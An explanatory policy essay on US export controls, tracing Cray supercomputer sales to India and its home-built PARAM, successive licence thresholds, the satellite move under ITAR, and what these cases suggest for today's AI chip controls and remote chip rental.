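India wanted at least two American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards for one $15 million machine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India eventually received a Cray X-MP for its weather centre in New Delhi. Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* describes it as a machine of limited power that stayed under direct US security until 1994. The safeguards seem to have worked at least once. In 1992 the Indian press reported that engineers working on a combat aircraft and missiles had tried to use the computer and been turned away.

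The second purchase failed. Auerbach's *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993), a Washington Post report, describes a $10 million supercomputer that Cray built around 1990 for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. US officials argued for two years over how to stop India from using it for nuclear weapons and missiles. They never formally refused the sale, but India gave up waiting in December 1992. Martin and Raghuram write more loosely that the United States had "denied" India a Cray in about 1989.

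By then India had an alternative from its own Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which it had founded in 1988 after export controls hindered its attempts to buy from the United States. The centre introduced the PARAM 8000 in 1991, with a speed of one billion calculations per second, according to Computerworld's *India agency offers build-to-order supercomputer*. That was more than six times the threshold for a supercomputer in a 1988 US law. Auerbach reports that by March 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray meant for Bangalore and cost $350,000.

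The comparison makes the PARAM look better than it was. The Cray used 11-year-old technology, and the best Crays were far more powerful than either machine. The PARAM also got its speed by linking up to 256 small computers, which helps only with problems that can be divided into many parts. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the US government admitted that its speed measure had not distinguished such machines from purpose-built supercomputers. In 1998 US officials believed that PARAMs could reach about 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops), but India would not let them test one. American and Japanese companies were then competing to sell machines of 20,000 Mtops and above.

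India therefore took about three years after founding the centre to match an old Cray on paper, and a decade later it was still far behind the best machines. Whether that was good enough depends on the use. The US Energy Department concluded in 1998 that computers of 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops could help India's nuclear weapons programme, now that India had data from its nuclear tests that May. The PARAM was within that range if the American estimate of its performance was right.

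The PARAM also came without an American guard, and India could use it for weapons research and sell it to whomever it liked, so the replacement clearly had fewer safeguards against military use. Exports were small by either available account. Auerbach counts 14 buyers by early 1993, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes. According to *Fray over Cray*, C-DAC had sold 30 machines by 1996 but only four abroad, fewer than Auerbach's list implies three years earlier.

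Cray's director of trade affairs said the US government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. Gary Milhollin, who led the Wisconsin Project, thought the policy had succeeded because it forced India to build its own computer. He compared that computer to a pistol and a Cray to an assault rifle. Both accepted that the control had led India to build its own machine, but they disagreed about the control's purpose. The control lost Cray a sale and delayed India by several years, but it also gave India an industry that could build many machines for the price of one Cray. That industry might have appeared anyway, since cheap processors were letting other countries, such as Bulgaria, build similar computers.

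### Raising the thresholds

The processors that made the PARAM possible also made the American thresholds hard to keep. By 1993 the rules covered some ordinary workstations, and an industry association complained that buyers could turn others into supercomputers like "a Lego set". The government raised the level several times:

| Year | Computers that the US treated as supercomputers or that needed a licence |
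|---|---|
| 1991 | Above 195 Mtops |
| 1993 | From 2,000 Mtops |
| 1996 | Above 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers in countries such as China, Russia and India; from 2,000 for military buyers there |

Goodman and colleagues supplied the main argument for the 1996 change. They looked for a threshold that governments could enforce and that would still cover important military uses. They judged that computers below 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were too small, too numerous and too easy to upgrade or resell for any government to track. The first group of important military uses above that level began at about 7,000 Mtops. A threshold between the two made sense in 1995, but they expected the lowest enforceable level to reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997, passing the level where that first group began.

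GAO's auditors found no data or analysis behind the claim that computers below these levels were impossible to control. They also found little sign of foreign replacements. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion audit with the same main title, reports that American companies dominated foreign sales and knew of no sale lost to a foreign competitor in the group of countries that included China, Russia and India. Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. The auditors give an estimate of about 2,500 Mtops for China's own machines. China claimed 13,000 for its latest, which US officials had not confirmed. According to an Energy Department official, Russia had never built a computer rated above 2,000 Mtops.

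The lack of lost sales is weaker evidence than it looks, because American companies had been free to sell most of these computers for more than two years. But the auditors' figures on foreign machines suggest that the United States raised its threshold well before other suppliers could have replaced American ones. The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a Cold War idea that made little sense in open markets. It worried that American computers would spread through resellers regardless of the rules.

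Buyers then had less need for a replacement. The Commerce Department issued 395 licences for such computers in 1995 but only 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 77 high-performance computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences. Exporters also illegally sent 17 to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An Indian programme that existed because of the controls now had to compete with Cray in India.

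Some later increases in the limit were better justified than others. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected single chips to pass 2,000 Mtops by early 2000, so a limit at that level would soon have covered ordinary office computers. But a further increase in 2002 rested partly on a forecast that machines with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available. IT World Canada reported that GAO found only one company out of ten that had such a machine. In the summary of its 2002 report *Export Controls*, GAO warned that the higher limit would let countries of concern buy computers they had struggled to build.

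### Satellites under the rules for weapons

In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites and their parts to its munitions list, after allegations that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. The State Department controls items on this list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A foreign company that put one American part into a satellite might need US permission to send the whole satellite to a launch site.

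European companies already made satellites, so many buyers had an immediate alternative. Removing the American parts took longer. In a 2007 study, BIS found that foreign competitors were advertising "ITAR-free" products within eight years of the change. A large American company later told the agency that a foreign competitor had designed an ITAR-free satellite so that customers could launch it on China's Long March rocket. Others said that some foreign buyers would pay more to avoid a controlled part, and that European companies would ask a local supplier to design a substitute.

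The 2007 study put the US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue at 63 per cent in 1996–1998 and 41 per cent in 2002–2005. It attributed $588 million a year in lost foreign sales to ITAR. Both findings appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), which reports a larger survey.

That survey was compulsory, and 3,780 companies, universities and other organisations completed it between June 2012 and April 2013. Of the 995 that had used the export control system for space products, about 35 per cent reported losing sales to foreign competitors from 2009 to 2012 because of export controls. They gave their losses as ranges, and BIS added up the low ends and the high ends separately to get a total of $988 million to $2 billion, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. Most put their losses below $2 million, while two put theirs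 above $100 million.

These figures are the companies' own guesses about sales they never made, and the companies knew that the government was considering looser rules, which may have given them a reason to guess high. BIS also had a stake, since the planned reform would move many satellite products from the State Department's control to its own. The figures could also be too low, because 336 respondents said they had avoided exporting ITAR products altogether, and a company that never bids may not count a lost sale. The industry's estimate is much higher. Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* gives the Aerospace Industries Association's figure of $21 billion in lost satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, about $2 billion a year.

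The survey can't produce a displacement rate. It counts sales that went to foreign competitors but leaves out customers who waited or cancelled.

ITAR probably explains only part of the fall in the US share. BIS attributed $588 million a year in lost sales to ITAR, which would equal a fall of 22 percentage points only if the world market were worth about $2.7 billion. In a hypothetical market of $6 billion, the same fall would be worth $1.3 billion, and the sales attributed to ITAR would explain less than half of it. The study's first period was also during the telecoms boom of the late 1990s and its second came after the crash, which could have changed who was ordering satellites. In a presentation of the later survey, Nelson lists foreign competition and uneven demand alongside export controls among the problems that larger companies reported.

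Whether the replacements were less careful depends on the customer. A satellite designed for launch in China avoids the very control that the United States wanted. But the surveyed exporters' leading foreign markets were Canada, Japan, France, Britain and Germany. When a Canadian buyer chose a French part over an American one, the United States lost a sale, but its security probably suffered little.

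In May 2014 BIS published new rules for most commercial, scientific and civil satellites and their parts, according to SatNews' *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed* (2014). Sixteen critical technologies stayed on the munitions list. The United States had kept the stricter rules for 15 years, and 128 organisations in the survey said that export controls had helped to create foreign competitors.

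### How AI chips compare

AI chips, like supercomputers in 1984, have few suppliers. Japan, the second supplier of supercomputers, was an ally and could agree to the same conditions. But the main alternative to American AI chips comes from Huawei, which is based in China, the country the controls target.

Quantity matters much more for AI than it did for supercomputers. One supercomputer could serve a weather service or a weapons laboratory, so India could meet much of its need with a few machines of its own. Aolani reportedly planned an order of about 36,000 chips for ByteDance. A replacement supplier has to match both the chips' design and that volume, which should keep displacement low for longer. The volume also makes the old safeguards harder to apply. A government could know where 44 supercomputers were and assign someone to watch each one, but a few hundred AI chips can disappear from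 a large shipment.

In 1985, someone abroad who wanted to use a supercomputer usually needed a visa to visit it or a terminal connected to it. A company in Beijing can now rent thousands of chips in Malaysia without sending anyone there. The US rule of November 2026 returns to the principle agreed with Japan that access matters as much as ownership, but it has to cover far more users. Rented chips still stay in a known building, where the operator could keep logs like those the IBM engineer checked in China.

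Fixed thresholds also become stricter as chips improve. The 2026 limit allows a Chinese tenant fewer than half as many B200s as older H100s. If ordinary businesses need as much computing power in ten years as AI training does now, BIS will have to raise the limit or license routine commerce, as it did with workstations in the early 1990s.

Satellite makers escaped ITAR by replacing the American parts. Chip designers would find that harder, because BIS also claims control over foreign chips made with American technology. To escape that claim, Huawei would have to replace American design software and factory equipment as well as American parts.
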